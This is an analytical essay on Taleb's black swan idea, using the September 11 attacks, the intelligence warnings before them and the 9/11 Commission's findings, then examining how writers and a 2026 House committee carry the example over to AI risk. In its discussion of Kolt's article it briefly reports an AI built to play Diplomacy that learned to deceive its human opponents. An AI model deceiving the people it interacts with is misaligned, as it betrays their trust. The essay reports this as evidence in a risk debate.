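# The September 11 attacks as a black swan example in arguments about AI catastrophe

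## What Taleb said about September 11

Nassim Nicholas Taleb defined a black swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable once people have explained it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are one of his main examples. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed the example or the label to argue for preparing for unprecedented catastrophes, and since August 2026 a committee of the US Congress has done so too.

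On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. Taleb, who lived through the start of the Lebanese civil war, worked as a trader who bet on rare events before he became known for his books about uncertainty.

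In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) gives three attributes of a black swan event. It is an outlier, "because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And people concoct explanations afterwards that make it seem explainable and predictable.

The third attribute is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than it was before. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, attributed the bias to memory, because people store the past as a compressed story and forget whatever does not fit. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2016) object in *The curse of the Black Swan* that people, and historians above all, show this bias about virtually every event, so it hardly separates black swans from other events. That seems right, and the attribute is more useful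 as a warning about evidence. When somebody claims after a disaster that the signs were all there, it matters a great deal whether anyone wrote them down beforehand.

The second attribute involves tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are rare but so large that they can outweigh all the ordinary ones. The tails are the thin ends of a graph of probabilities. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, whose tails shrink so fast that, as Taleb remarks, nobody will ever meet a person 200 miles tall. Prices have no such physical limit, and in the German hyperinflation a currency could go from one to a billion. Many quantities like this follow a power law, in which the frequency of events falls slowly as their size grows. If frequency falls with the square of size, for example, events ten times as large are still a hundredth as common. On a bell curve, nobody should expect to see an event ten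 standard deviations from the average in the lifetime of the universe.

Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) uses the example of oil traders in 1971 to show how badly the wrong probability curve can mislead. Traders using a bell curve would have thought a price shock the size of the coming oil crisis impossible, while a curve with fatter tails would have shown it as rare but well within possibility. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), however, attributes black swans to incomplete knowledge and says fat tails only make their consequences worse. Nearly all of the argument about September 11 concerns incomplete knowledge.

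### The attack that was not supposed to happen

The best-known use of September 11 in the prologue is an argument that the attack succeeded because it was unexpected. In steps, Taleb reasons like this:

1. Suppose that on September 10 the risk had been "reasonably conceivable".
2. The authorities would then have thought it worth their attention and put up defences: fighter planes above the twin towers, locked bulletproof doors on the cockpits.
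3. With those defences in place, the attack would not have taken place, "period".
4. The attack did take place, so the risk was not reasonably conceivable, and its being unexpected was part of what caused it.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which treats conceiving of a danger and acting on it as one condition. People can conceive of a danger and still do nothing because they rank it low or lack money or authority. Mueller and Stewart note that for years before 2001 people had mused about a hijacked airliner being flown into a prominent target. If "conceivable" means that somebody had thought of it, then step 2 is false.

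On a more charitable reading, "conceivable" means that the people with the power to act took the risk seriously enough to spend money on it. Step 2 is then close to true by definition, but the argument shows only that those people did not take the risk seriously enough to act, not that they could not have. *Davies on Taleb* (2025), a note on the writer Dan Davies's criticism of the book, describes most black swans as things that you could have predicted but didn't, because attention is finite. It also includes an imagined reply on Taleb's behalf, that the failure lies in how people think about probabilities and not in nobody having thought of the possibility. That reply is plausible, but it abandons the strong reading.

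Taleb's point about the enemy holds on either reading. An attacker who watches the defender will look for an attack that nobody is guarding against, so the attacks that succeed will tend to be surprising. Taleb accepts that if the cockpit doors had been locked, something else might have happened, and he does not know what. Knowing that New York is an easy target may be of little use once the enemy knows that you know, though a defender who forces an enemy from the best plan to the second best has still gained something. Taleb's restaurant example has the same structure, because rivals would already have copied any recipe for success that everyone could see.

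Taleb then makes the same argument about the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He writes that it would have done less damage if people had expected it, because fewer people would have lived in the affected areas and there would have been an early warning system.

Half of the extension holds. Taleb introduces both examples by saying that being unexpected can cause black swans and can also make them worse. September 11 is an example of the first, because the attack would not have happened if it had been expected. The tsunami can only be an example of the second, because the earthquake would have happened anyway and expecting it could only have reduced the deaths. So far the two examples are different but compatible.

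The strategic part does not apply to natural hazards. A sea wall on one stretch of coast does not make an earthquake more likely to strike another. Specific knowledge of a natural hazard stays useful after everyone has learned it, and defences against it add up from year to year, whereas a defence against a clever enemy may only move the attack somewhere else. It would therefore be wrong to apply to tsunamis the lesson from September 11 that specific knowledge can be inconsequential.

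Taleb ends the tsunami passage by saying that what you know cannot really hurt you, which is too strong even for natural disasters. Japan, as Mueller and Stewart point out, had been building defences against tsunamis for centuries, and the tsunami of 2011 still killed nearly 20,000 people. The Japanese knew this kind of event very well, but not when it would come or how large it would be.

### The legislator nobody thanked

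A few pages later, Taleb imagines a legislator who pushes through a law, in force from September 10, 2001, requiring continuously locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airliner in case terrorists decide to fly planes into the World Trade Center. The doors are expensive for the struggling airlines and unpopular with their staff. The law prevents the attacks, so nobody learns that there was anything to prevent. The legislator gets no statue, his obituary doesn't mention the law, and the public, seeing only wasted money, may well vote him out. After the real attacks, recognition went to people on television, including the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who, according to Taleb, received a huge bonus after ringing the opening bell.

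This is a good argument about incentives, and it doesn't depend on what anyone could have predicted. It fits poorly with the conceivability argument, because the legislator has conceived of the attack in detail and still had to fight for the law. Taleb calls the scenario "lunacy", perhaps to reconcile the two arguments by suggesting that one person could have thought of the attack but no normal political process would have acted on it.

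Taleb does not dwell on the fact that voters cannot distinguish a legislator who prevented a catastrophe from one who spent a fortune on a danger that was never coming. The thought experiment shows that some precautions that look useless are valuable, but it doesn't help us identify which ones. Anyone selling an expensive precaution can claim to be the unthanked legislator.

Taleb also complains that people learned "precise rules for avoiding Islamic prototerrorists and tall buildings" instead of learning that some events are largely unpredictable. He compares them with the French after the First World War, who built the Maginot Line along the route of the last German invasion, and Hitler went around it.

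The comparison works for an enemy who can go around a defence. But a locked cockpit door is itself a very precise rule, and a few paragraphs later Taleb's thought experiment treats it as the right precaution. In Taleb's defence, the door stops any hijacker from taking the controls, whatever the motive or target, so it is more general than it looks. But this also means that "precise" and "general" are matters of degree, and that a rule learned from one disaster can protect against others.

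### A black swan for whom?

Taleb qualifies the example in a footnote to the revised prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*. He writes that the most severe mistake in interpreting the idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for all observers. The attacks were a black swan for the victims, "but certainly not to the perpetrators".

The footnote was added in the second edition of *The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2010), published in May 2010. The 2007 first edition has the same passage on September 11 without the footnote, and its table of contents does not list the Postscript that the footnote cites. A review from that summer, *The Black Swan, Second Edition* (O'Rourke, 2010), describes the second edition's new essay, "On Robustness and Fragility", as partly a response to critics. The idea was not entirely new, since chapter 4 of the first edition already had a section called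 "A Black Swan Is Relative to Knowledge". That chapter also contains Taleb's example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until shortly before Thanksgiving. Each meal gives the turkey more reason for confidence, so the slaughter comes as a total surprise to it, though not to the butcher.

The Postscript gave a reason for making the black swan label relative to the observer. Mises Brasil's *Making sense of The Black Swan* points to a section of it titled "Probability Has to Be Subjective". If a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, then an event can be improbable only for a particular person, given what that person knows. By 2017 Taleb had included the observer in his definition, which *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) quotes as a highly unexpected event "for a given observer".

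Some researchers have tried to build the objective test that Taleb rules out. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) counts an event as a black swan if it is larger than both anything previously observed and the upper limit estimated from the earlier data. By this test, September 11 and the First World War are black swans, and so is the number of goals scored by the footballer Lionel Messi. The stock market crash of October 1987, which Taleb lived through as a trader and calls a black swan, is only a grey one. The test is a reasonable way to check whether an event broke the statistical pattern of its kind, but it cannot be used to determine whether anyone in Washington or al-Qaeda was expecting it.

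On the relative reading, the attacks could be a black swan for some people even if others foresaw them, so finding someone who foresaw them does not refute Taleb. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls such cases "unknown knowns", meaning things that we do not know but others do. He separates them from events that nobody knows about and from events that people have considered but judged too improbable to worry about. The details of the plot were an unknown known for the American government, since the plotters knew them.

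Taleb's own footnote makes the label relative to the observer, so "September 11 was a black swan" describes the state of mind of a particular group of people rather than the attacks themselves. It leaves open whether those people could have known better with the information they had or could have got. Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, can therefore consistently list September 11 among events that should not have come as a surprise but did. Anyone who uses the example to show that catastrophes are unforeseeable needs a stronger claim that doesn't depend on the observer, which Taleb's footnote rules out.

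### The 2004 essay and the Commission

Taleb had made most of these points three years before the book. *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* appeared in The New York Times on April 8, 2004, the day Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, testified before the 9/11 Commission.

Taleb had made a looser version of the conceivability argument before the book. He wrote that if "a terrorist attack" had been a conceivable risk on September 10, it would "likely" not have happened. This implies that a terrorist attack was inconceivable, which is hard to accept because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center itself in 1993. The book narrows the claim to "the risk", apparently meaning this kind of attack, and replaces "likely" with "period". The narrowing improves the argument, but the added certainty is unsupported.

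The essay mainly criticizes the Commission's mandate to give a full accounting of the attacks and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. Taleb sees three flaws in this mandate. Focusing on the details of the last attack draws attention away from the next one, which will be different. Hindsight leads investigators to overestimate negligence. And a system that rewards measurable results cannot reward someone for a disaster that did not occur.

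Taleb's most valuable point in the essay is about negligence. Infinite vigilance is impossible, so he wants investigators to compare any lapse with the normal rate of negligence for all the events that seemed possible at the time, including those that never happened. If an agency neglects nine out of ten warnings on every subject, its neglect of the one about the disaster that occurred is little evidence that it treated that warning unusually badly, though it may show that the agency neglects too many warnings. The comparison requires a count of the other warnings, which Taleb did not make. He only states that the risk of terrorism was less obvious to a reasonable person in government before the attacks than it seemed afterwards. He was also judging only the Commission's mandate and some hearings, because its report, which included an account of the warnings, did not come out until that July.

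### Robustness instead of prediction

Taleb ends the essay by asking society to reward people, and not ridicule them, "for thinking the impossible". In the book, he gives the more practical advice that, since black swans are unpredictable, we need to adjust to their existence and stop naïvely trying to predict them. In a second footnote new to the revised prologue, in *On the Plumage of Birds*, he writes that the problem becomes much easier if we focus on robustness to errors instead of better predictions. Robustness is the ability to withstand a shock without having predicted it.

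Taleb's favourite illustration is the human body. In a passage from the Postscript, reproduced in *Building a Black Swan-robust society*, he jokes that an economist would find it inefficient to carry two lungs and two kidneys. The spare kidney is a waste on ordinary days, but it keeps its owner alive after an accident, whether or not anyone foresaw it. For investors he recommends a "barbell", which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2018) describes as combining low-risk investments with some that could profit hugely from a good surprise.

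The advice rests on a claim that one can measure fragility without knowing any probabilities. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* tests for fragility by looking at how harm grows with the size of the shock. If a shock twice as large does much more than twice the harm, the system is fragile to shocks of that kind. For example, a person who falls ten metres once is hurt far more than one who falls one metre ten times, and we can know this without knowing how likely either is to happen.

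Taleb's focus on fragility is an attractive way around the forecasting problem, but it still requires some foresight. He writes of fragility to "a certain class of events", and somebody has to choose the class. Protection against one class may be useless against another, as a second kidney is against a lion attack. Locked cockpit doors make an airline robust to all kinds of hijackers, including ones nobody has imagined, but someone must first decide that a stranger at the controls is worth worrying about.

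## The warnings before the attacks

Some American officials had worried about exactly that before 2001, and official investigators later published what those officials knew. In intelligence work, strategic warning is knowledge that a certain enemy intends a serious attack, without its time, place or method. Tactical warning is knowledge of a particular plot that is specific enough to stop it. The government had plenty of strategic warning about al-Qaeda but no tactical warning. According to the *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* (2002) of Congress's Joint Inquiry, none of the government's intelligence identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. The government also had scattered reports about aircraft as weapons, and a few leads on al-Qaeda members already in the country.

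### Knowing that an attack was coming

In July 1995 the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement for policymakers. They expected the danger to grow over the next several years and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, is much more critical of the agencies' later work. When they updated the estimate in 1997, they gave Osama bin Laden three sentences in six pages and did not mention al-Qaeda, although new intelligence had shown that he ran his own terrorist group. They completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

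By the summer of 2001, warnings were frequent. *The System Was Blinking Red*, chapter 8 of the 9/11 Commission's report, takes its title from a remark by George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Top officials received a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Planning High-Profile Attacks", and one intelligence report referred to something "very, very, very, very" big. American commanders put troops in six countries on the highest level of alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain.

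Officials took nearly all of their precautions abroad, because they expected the attack there. On July 5 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, gathered the domestic agencies for a CIA briefing. Attendees recalled being told not to pass the information on, though a White House official remembered telling them to do what they could with it. A representative of the immigration service asked for a summary to send to field offices but never got one.

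On August 6 President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack at home. Most of it was historical, but the CIA's analysts also mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks" and wrote that the FBI had about 70 investigations under way that it considered related to bin Laden. Bush later said he had found that number heartening. The CIA had repeated what the FBI told it, and nobody checked what the number was based on. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack in the United States again before September 11.

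The strategic warning reached the highest levels of government but not the people who guarded airports and borders. The foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks on Americans overseas, the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of cells at home, and nobody was looking for foreigners entering the country to attack it. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain that the summer's reports related to the September 11 plot at all.

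### Aircraft as weapons

The idea of crashing an aircraft into a building had come up many times. Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to fly it into the Eiffel Tower, though they more likely planned to blow the plane up over Paris. In 1995 an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, told Philippine police that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, but could not corroborate the report.

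In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise on a similar attack, in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and had no way to get them. The exercise ended without a solution. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

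In August 1999, analysts in the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few ways in which bin Laden might use an airliner, but judged it unlikely. They wrongly assumed that he would want to trade hostages for prisoners, which a suicide crash would make impossible. The FAA later mentioned suicide hijackings on a CD-ROM for airlines, but added that no group seemed to be considering them. It ordered no new security measures on board aircraft in the summer before the attacks.

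### Leads on people in the country

On July 10, 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to two agents in New York about an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" at flight schools in Arizona. He suspected that bin Laden was sending students there. He wanted the bureau to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office did nothing with it. The agent had in mind a bomb planted on an aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting on his memo would have uncovered the plot.

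Five weeks later the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying and was paying to learn how to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents could search his laptop only if they had evidence of a crime or evidence that he was working for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. Headquarters thought they had neither. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people worked up, a Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center".

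On August 23, CIA director George Tenet heard a briefing on Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered the case the FBI's business and did not raise it with anyone at the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until September 11. On September 13, the British passed on intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, which would have settled the argument over whether agents could search his laptop.

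The best leads concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who were both on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had watched Mihdhar attend a meeting of al-Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa. It lost the two men in Bangkok, put neither on a watchlist and did not tell the FBI about the visa. In March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and did nothing with that either. The 9/11 Commission describes four chances in 2001 to pick up the trail:

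1. In January an informant looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and was 90 percent certain that it showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole three months earlier. This made Mihdhar look much more dangerous, but the CIA did not resume the search for him or tell the FBI.
2. In May a CIA officer working at the FBI went back over the old cables, including the ones about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". He was thinking about Malaysia, and made no effort to find out whether the men were in America.
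3. On June 11 an FBI analyst showed some of the photographs to the agents investigating the Cole bombing. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and about Hazmi's travel. Nobody asked him, and he didn't volunteer it. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and landed in New York on July 4.
4. On August 21 an FBI analyst posted to the CIA found the cable about Hazmi and understood at once what it meant. Both men were on the watchlist within three days. A colleague at the FBI asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. She also told an agent on the Cole case that he could not join in, because she misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal work. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before, and on September 11 he asked the Los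 Angeles office for help.

The 9/11 Commission thought that detaining the two men could have derailed the plan, but that the searchers would have needed both luck and skill to find them in time. It doubted that the watchlist alone would have stopped the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al-Qaeda coped when some of its other operatives failed to get into the country.

### "Failure of imagination"

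The 9/11 Commission sorts the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The best remembered is the failure of imagination, meaning that the government did not think through how an enemy might attack it. The phrase is a little misleading, since the record is full of people who did imagine such an attack. Clarke credited his own awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to anything from the intelligence agencies. The complaint is really that nobody had the job of working out what to do about the attacks people imagined.

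Intelligence officers had developed a method for this after Pearl Harbor, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, list telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators, and prepare defences. They did apply it to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For aircraft, they missed every step:

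1. **Imagine the attack.** The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed, from the enemy's point of view, how to use an aircraft as a weapon. Such an analysis would soon have turned up the plotters' main difficulty, which was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.
2. **List the indicators.** Given that difficulty, one indicator would be a suspected terrorist taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator. The Center drew up no such list.
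3. **Collect intelligence.** Nobody asked the agencies to look out for such people, so the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest set off no alarm.
4. **Prepare defences.** Nobody examined how to protect an airliner against suicidal hijackers, or anyone else against the airliner. A serious look could have led to hardened cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights and crews who expected a different kind of hijacking.

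The methods, in the words of the 9/11 Commission, "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

This is persuasive, though the investigators already knew which attack to apply the method to. In 2001 the analysts would have had to do the same for truck bombs, boats and much else, and every list of indicators produces false alarms. When the FBI circulated the facts about Moussaoui on September 4, it included a comment from the FAA that it was not unusual for Middle Easterners to attend American flight schools. But the FAA's list of hijacking scenarios was short, and the fourth step does not depend on sorting real alarms from false ones, because a locked cockpit door works whether or not anyone has spotted the hijacker.

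### Could anyone have put it together?

The 9/11 Commission, before judging anyone's conduct, quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the classic study of the surprise at Pearl Harbor. She observed that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. American officials in 1941 also had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack, but they thought the most likely target was Southeast Asia. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings.

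Wohlstetter's point explains a lot about the aircraft reports but less about the late leads, because the Minneapolis supervisor and the analyst who found Hazmi's cable had picked out the signals before the attacks. They couldn't get enough other people to treat those signals as urgent.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who published a dissent from the report in 2004 and a book on surprise attacks a year later, is more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in Anderson's *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argues that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and the plan looks unlikely to work. The victim discounts the danger for both reasons, and there are far more possible long-shot attacks by weak enemies than promising ones by strong enemies. This makes more sense as an explanation of why the attacks that succeed are often ones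 nobody was guarding against, since it can't mean that long shots usually succeed. That explanation is close to Taleb's point about the enemy.

In *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, however, Posner calls the FBI's performance before the attacks the most lacklustre of any agency. He cites its refusal to seek a warrant for Moussaoui's laptop, the "prescient" report from Arizona that headquarters ignored, and the fact that only two analysts covered bin Laden for the entire bureau. This criticism is compatible with his view that surprise attacks aren't preventable, since a better FBI would only have improved the odds. But "prescient" is generous to a report whose author was worried about bombs, and it suggests how easily hindsight can influence even a sceptic.

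Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, blames organisations more than individuals. She counts 11 missed opportunities at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and traces them to agencies that had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. The CIA was slow to put Mihdhar on a watchlist because it had never been in the habit of watchlisting al-Qaeda operatives. She doubts that more attention from the top would have made the difference. During the alert of December 1999, President Clinton's national security adviser met senior officials every day, but a customs inspector caught Ahmed Ressam on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. The inspector stopped him because he was fidgety, and she didn't recall anybody telling her to watch for terrorists.

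Zegart's best evidence comes from before the attacks, which makes it somewhat less vulnerable to hindsight. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government successfully implemented 35 of them and took no action on 268. This comes close to the comparison Taleb asked for in 2004, between a particular lapse and the normal rate of neglect. If officials ignored most of the advice they got about intelligence, their neglect of al-Qaeda needs no special explanation. That helps to excuse the individuals but hardly the government. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a proposal to reorganise an agency differs from a warning about an attack.

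Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, complains of "large holes and inaccuracies" in the official history in *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest. He attributes the late watchlisting to officers who did not follow existing procedures diligently enough, or who were so swamped by noise that the slightest inattention could make them miss a signal. In a 2011 piece about his own book for Page 99 Test, he maintains that the attack came "despite strong strategic warning from intelligence", which would leave more of the blame with policymakers.

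Pillar has a stake in this because he was the Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999. The report also quotes him, without naming him in the main text, arguing a few months before the attacks against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism. The strategic warning was strong by the summer of 2001, but the Center had only just set up a branch for strategic assessments, and its new chief started work on September 10. Falkenrath (2004), reviewing the report in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, takes nearly the opposite view of the history. A former homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, he thinks the report should become a basic text, but objects that its discussion of the four failures does not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

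### Taleb's definition against the record

Extreme impact is the part of Taleb's definition of a black swan that the attacks most easily meet. Before September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans.

Whether the attacks were an outlier depends on how specifically they are described. Taleb's test for an outlier is that "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". An al-Qaeda attack on Americans somewhere was clearly not an outlier, since the past pointed convincingly to one, and the 1995 estimate and the August 6 brief both pointed to attacks in the United States. Whether the deliberate crash of a hijacked airliner was an outlier depends on what counts as "convincingly", because the FAA's analysts had written the possibility down but thought it unlikely. Anyone who took it seriously could have thought of securing cockpit doors. Nobody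 outside al-Qaeda seems to have foreseen four airliners, those particular buildings and that date, but nearly every crime is an outlier when described in that much detail.

The claim is stronger when applied to the scale of the attacks. A week before them, Clarke sent Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, a note asking her to imagine the day after an attack, and even he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands. The claim is also stronger when applied to the public. As far as the 9/11 Commission could tell, no polling organisation in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 thought terrorism worth a question in a major national survey. The attacks were a black swan for most Americans, as Taleb's footnote allows, but the FAA's intelligence office had already considered such a scenario and thought it unlikely.

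Terje Aven's label "unknown knowns" fits the Counterterrorist Center's position fairly well, because suicide hijacking was on the FAA's list but the Center never analysed it. For the FAA, suicide hijacking fits better into his category of events dismissed as too improbable. The Center needed to ask other agencies what they knew, while the FAA needed to check its assumption that bin Laden wanted to bargain. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whose argument Claims Journal (2012) summarised, similarly separates truly unimaginable events from rare ones that people can and should anticipate. Suicide hijacking seems to belong with the rare ones.

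Hindsight bias certainly affects how people remember the Phoenix memo, and Taleb would probably say that it produced this whole list of warnings, because the investigators knew to look for aircraft. On March 23, 2001, Clarke warned Rice that terrorists might use a truck bomb, their "weapon of choice", to destroy the West Wing of the White House. If terrorists had done so, the investigators would have found that warning and written a chapter on truck bombs, and the FAA's paper on suicide hijackings would have gone unread. This is a good objection. The aircraft reports all date from before the attacks, but the investigators selected them from a very large number of reports, and they look much less impressive as predictions when read alongside the rest.

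The reply is much weaker for Mihdhar and Hazmi. They were two al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, which was reason enough to find them without knowing the method or the target, and it would have been just as good a reason if they had been planning a truck attack instead.

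## How the example is used in arguments about AI

Writers who carry September 11 over to artificial intelligence rarely spell out every step of the argument. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Almost nobody foresaw the attacks of September 11, and they were enormous.
2. The terrorism that people had seen up to September 10 therefore put no limit on what could happen the next day.
3. Advanced AI is also without precedent.
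4. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.
5. People should therefore prepare before the first catastrophe instead of waiting to learn from it.

The warnings make step 1 doubtful as stated, but step 2 does not depend on it. Anyone who had treated the number of Americans al-Qaeda had previously killed as an upper limit would have been wrong by a factor of about sixty, regardless of what the FBI had on file. But step 2 doesn't show how often past records are exceeded like this. People remember September 11 because it broke the record, and many unprecedented things cause no disaster.

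Step 4 is mostly right, though for reasons that have little to do with September 11. The absence of a catastrophe so far is reassuring only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent credence that AI is on course for a catastrophe. If the danger comes only from systems much more powerful than today's, there was perhaps a 95 percent chance of getting this far without one, against 100 percent if AI is safe. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the 20 percent should fall only to about 19. If dangerous AI would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by now, it should fall to about 11. The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger would be visible early, which a terrorist attack in 2001 can't settle. Taleb's turkey illustrates the point better, because a farmer who plans to kill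 it in November will still feed it until then.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone, because weak evidence of safety is not evidence of danger. The same reasoning would justify preparing for anything new. The argument needs a separate reason to think that AI in particular could be catastrophic.

### Yudkowsky, Kolt and Clarke

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, used the example in a 2008 chapter called *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. Following Taleb closely, he argues that hindsight bias makes people learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft, and the public blamed the intelligence agencies for missing a few warnings among a thousand others. People did not learn the general lesson that black swans happen and that we should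 prepare for the unanticipated.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the box-cutter ban is fair, since a hijacker can find another blade. But regulators also ordered reinforced cockpit doors, so they learned something more general. His remark about a thousand other warnings applies much better to the reports about aircraft than to the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi. The chapter covers global risks of every kind, and Yudkowsky made his case about AI in a separate chapter of the same book. He uses September 11 to recommend an attitude towards catastrophes in general, which is a modest and reasonable use of the example.

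In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt (2023) borrows Taleb's term but introduces it with the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rather than the September 11 attacks. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling the pandemic a black swan.

Kolt develops step 3 by arguing that AI progresses in jumps. One model went from failing completely at logic and maths questions to answering them almost perfectly, only because its developers trained it for longer. Another, built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. If abilities can appear without warning, harms can too. Kolt concedes in a note that developers can sometimes predict what a larger model will do, so the pattern does not always hold.

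He also explains that companies won't prepare on their own, because they are racing each other and don't pay for most of the damage. If a tool that writes computer code leaves security holes in it, the people harmed most are the users of the finished software, who have never dealt with the company that made the tool. This is the most convincing part of the article, but it doesn't depend on black swans, because a developer who could foresee the harm perfectly would still have too little reason to prevent it.

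Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles for regulators. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harms, use varied strategies that are unlikely to fail at the same time, choose strategies they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. The first principle is in tension with Kolt's claim that many of AI's large-scale risks are "unknown unknowns", which nobody can reliably forecast. He also lists several large-scale risks, including crop failures caused by automated farming and chemical weapons designed with drug-discovery software, and these are no longer unknown unknowns once he has named them.

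Richard Clarke, who had spent the summer of 2001 trying to get his colleagues to worry about al-Qaeda, focuses instead on disasters that were predicted. *Warnings* (2017), which he wrote with R. P. Eddy, examines experts who predicted disasters correctly and were ignored, then considers living people who may also prove right, including Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky therefore appears in this literature both as someone who thinks catastrophes come unannounced and as someone who has warned of one for years. Many people whose warnings were ignored turned out to be wrong, however. Clarke and Eddy offer criteria for identifying the correct warnings, but nobody can know how well these work until more of the predictions can be checked.

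### The House committee's review

The most prominent recent use of the example comes from Congress. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) followed a year of hearings and briefings. One witness was Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that he had advised the Biden White House on AI.

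Buchanan told the committee that the failure of imagination before September 11 had two parts. The government could not take seriously a threat that didn't fit its existing categories, and it could not connect information scattered among institutions. He thinks AI presents a similar challenge, because it is "advancing faster than our institutions are adapting" and private companies hold the most important data. According to IANS (2026), he added that attackers had already used AI in cyberespionage and ransomware.

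The passage that the committee quotes is about slow institutions and missing information, not human extinction. It resembles the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi, in which the CIA had the cables and the FBI had the agents, more than a black swan. In Terje Aven's terms, much of what the newest models can do is an unknown known for the government, because the companies know it and officials don't. This problem is easier than the one in 2001 in one respect. While nobody could ask al-Qaeda what it was planning, a government can ask a company what its models can do and pass a law requiring an answer.

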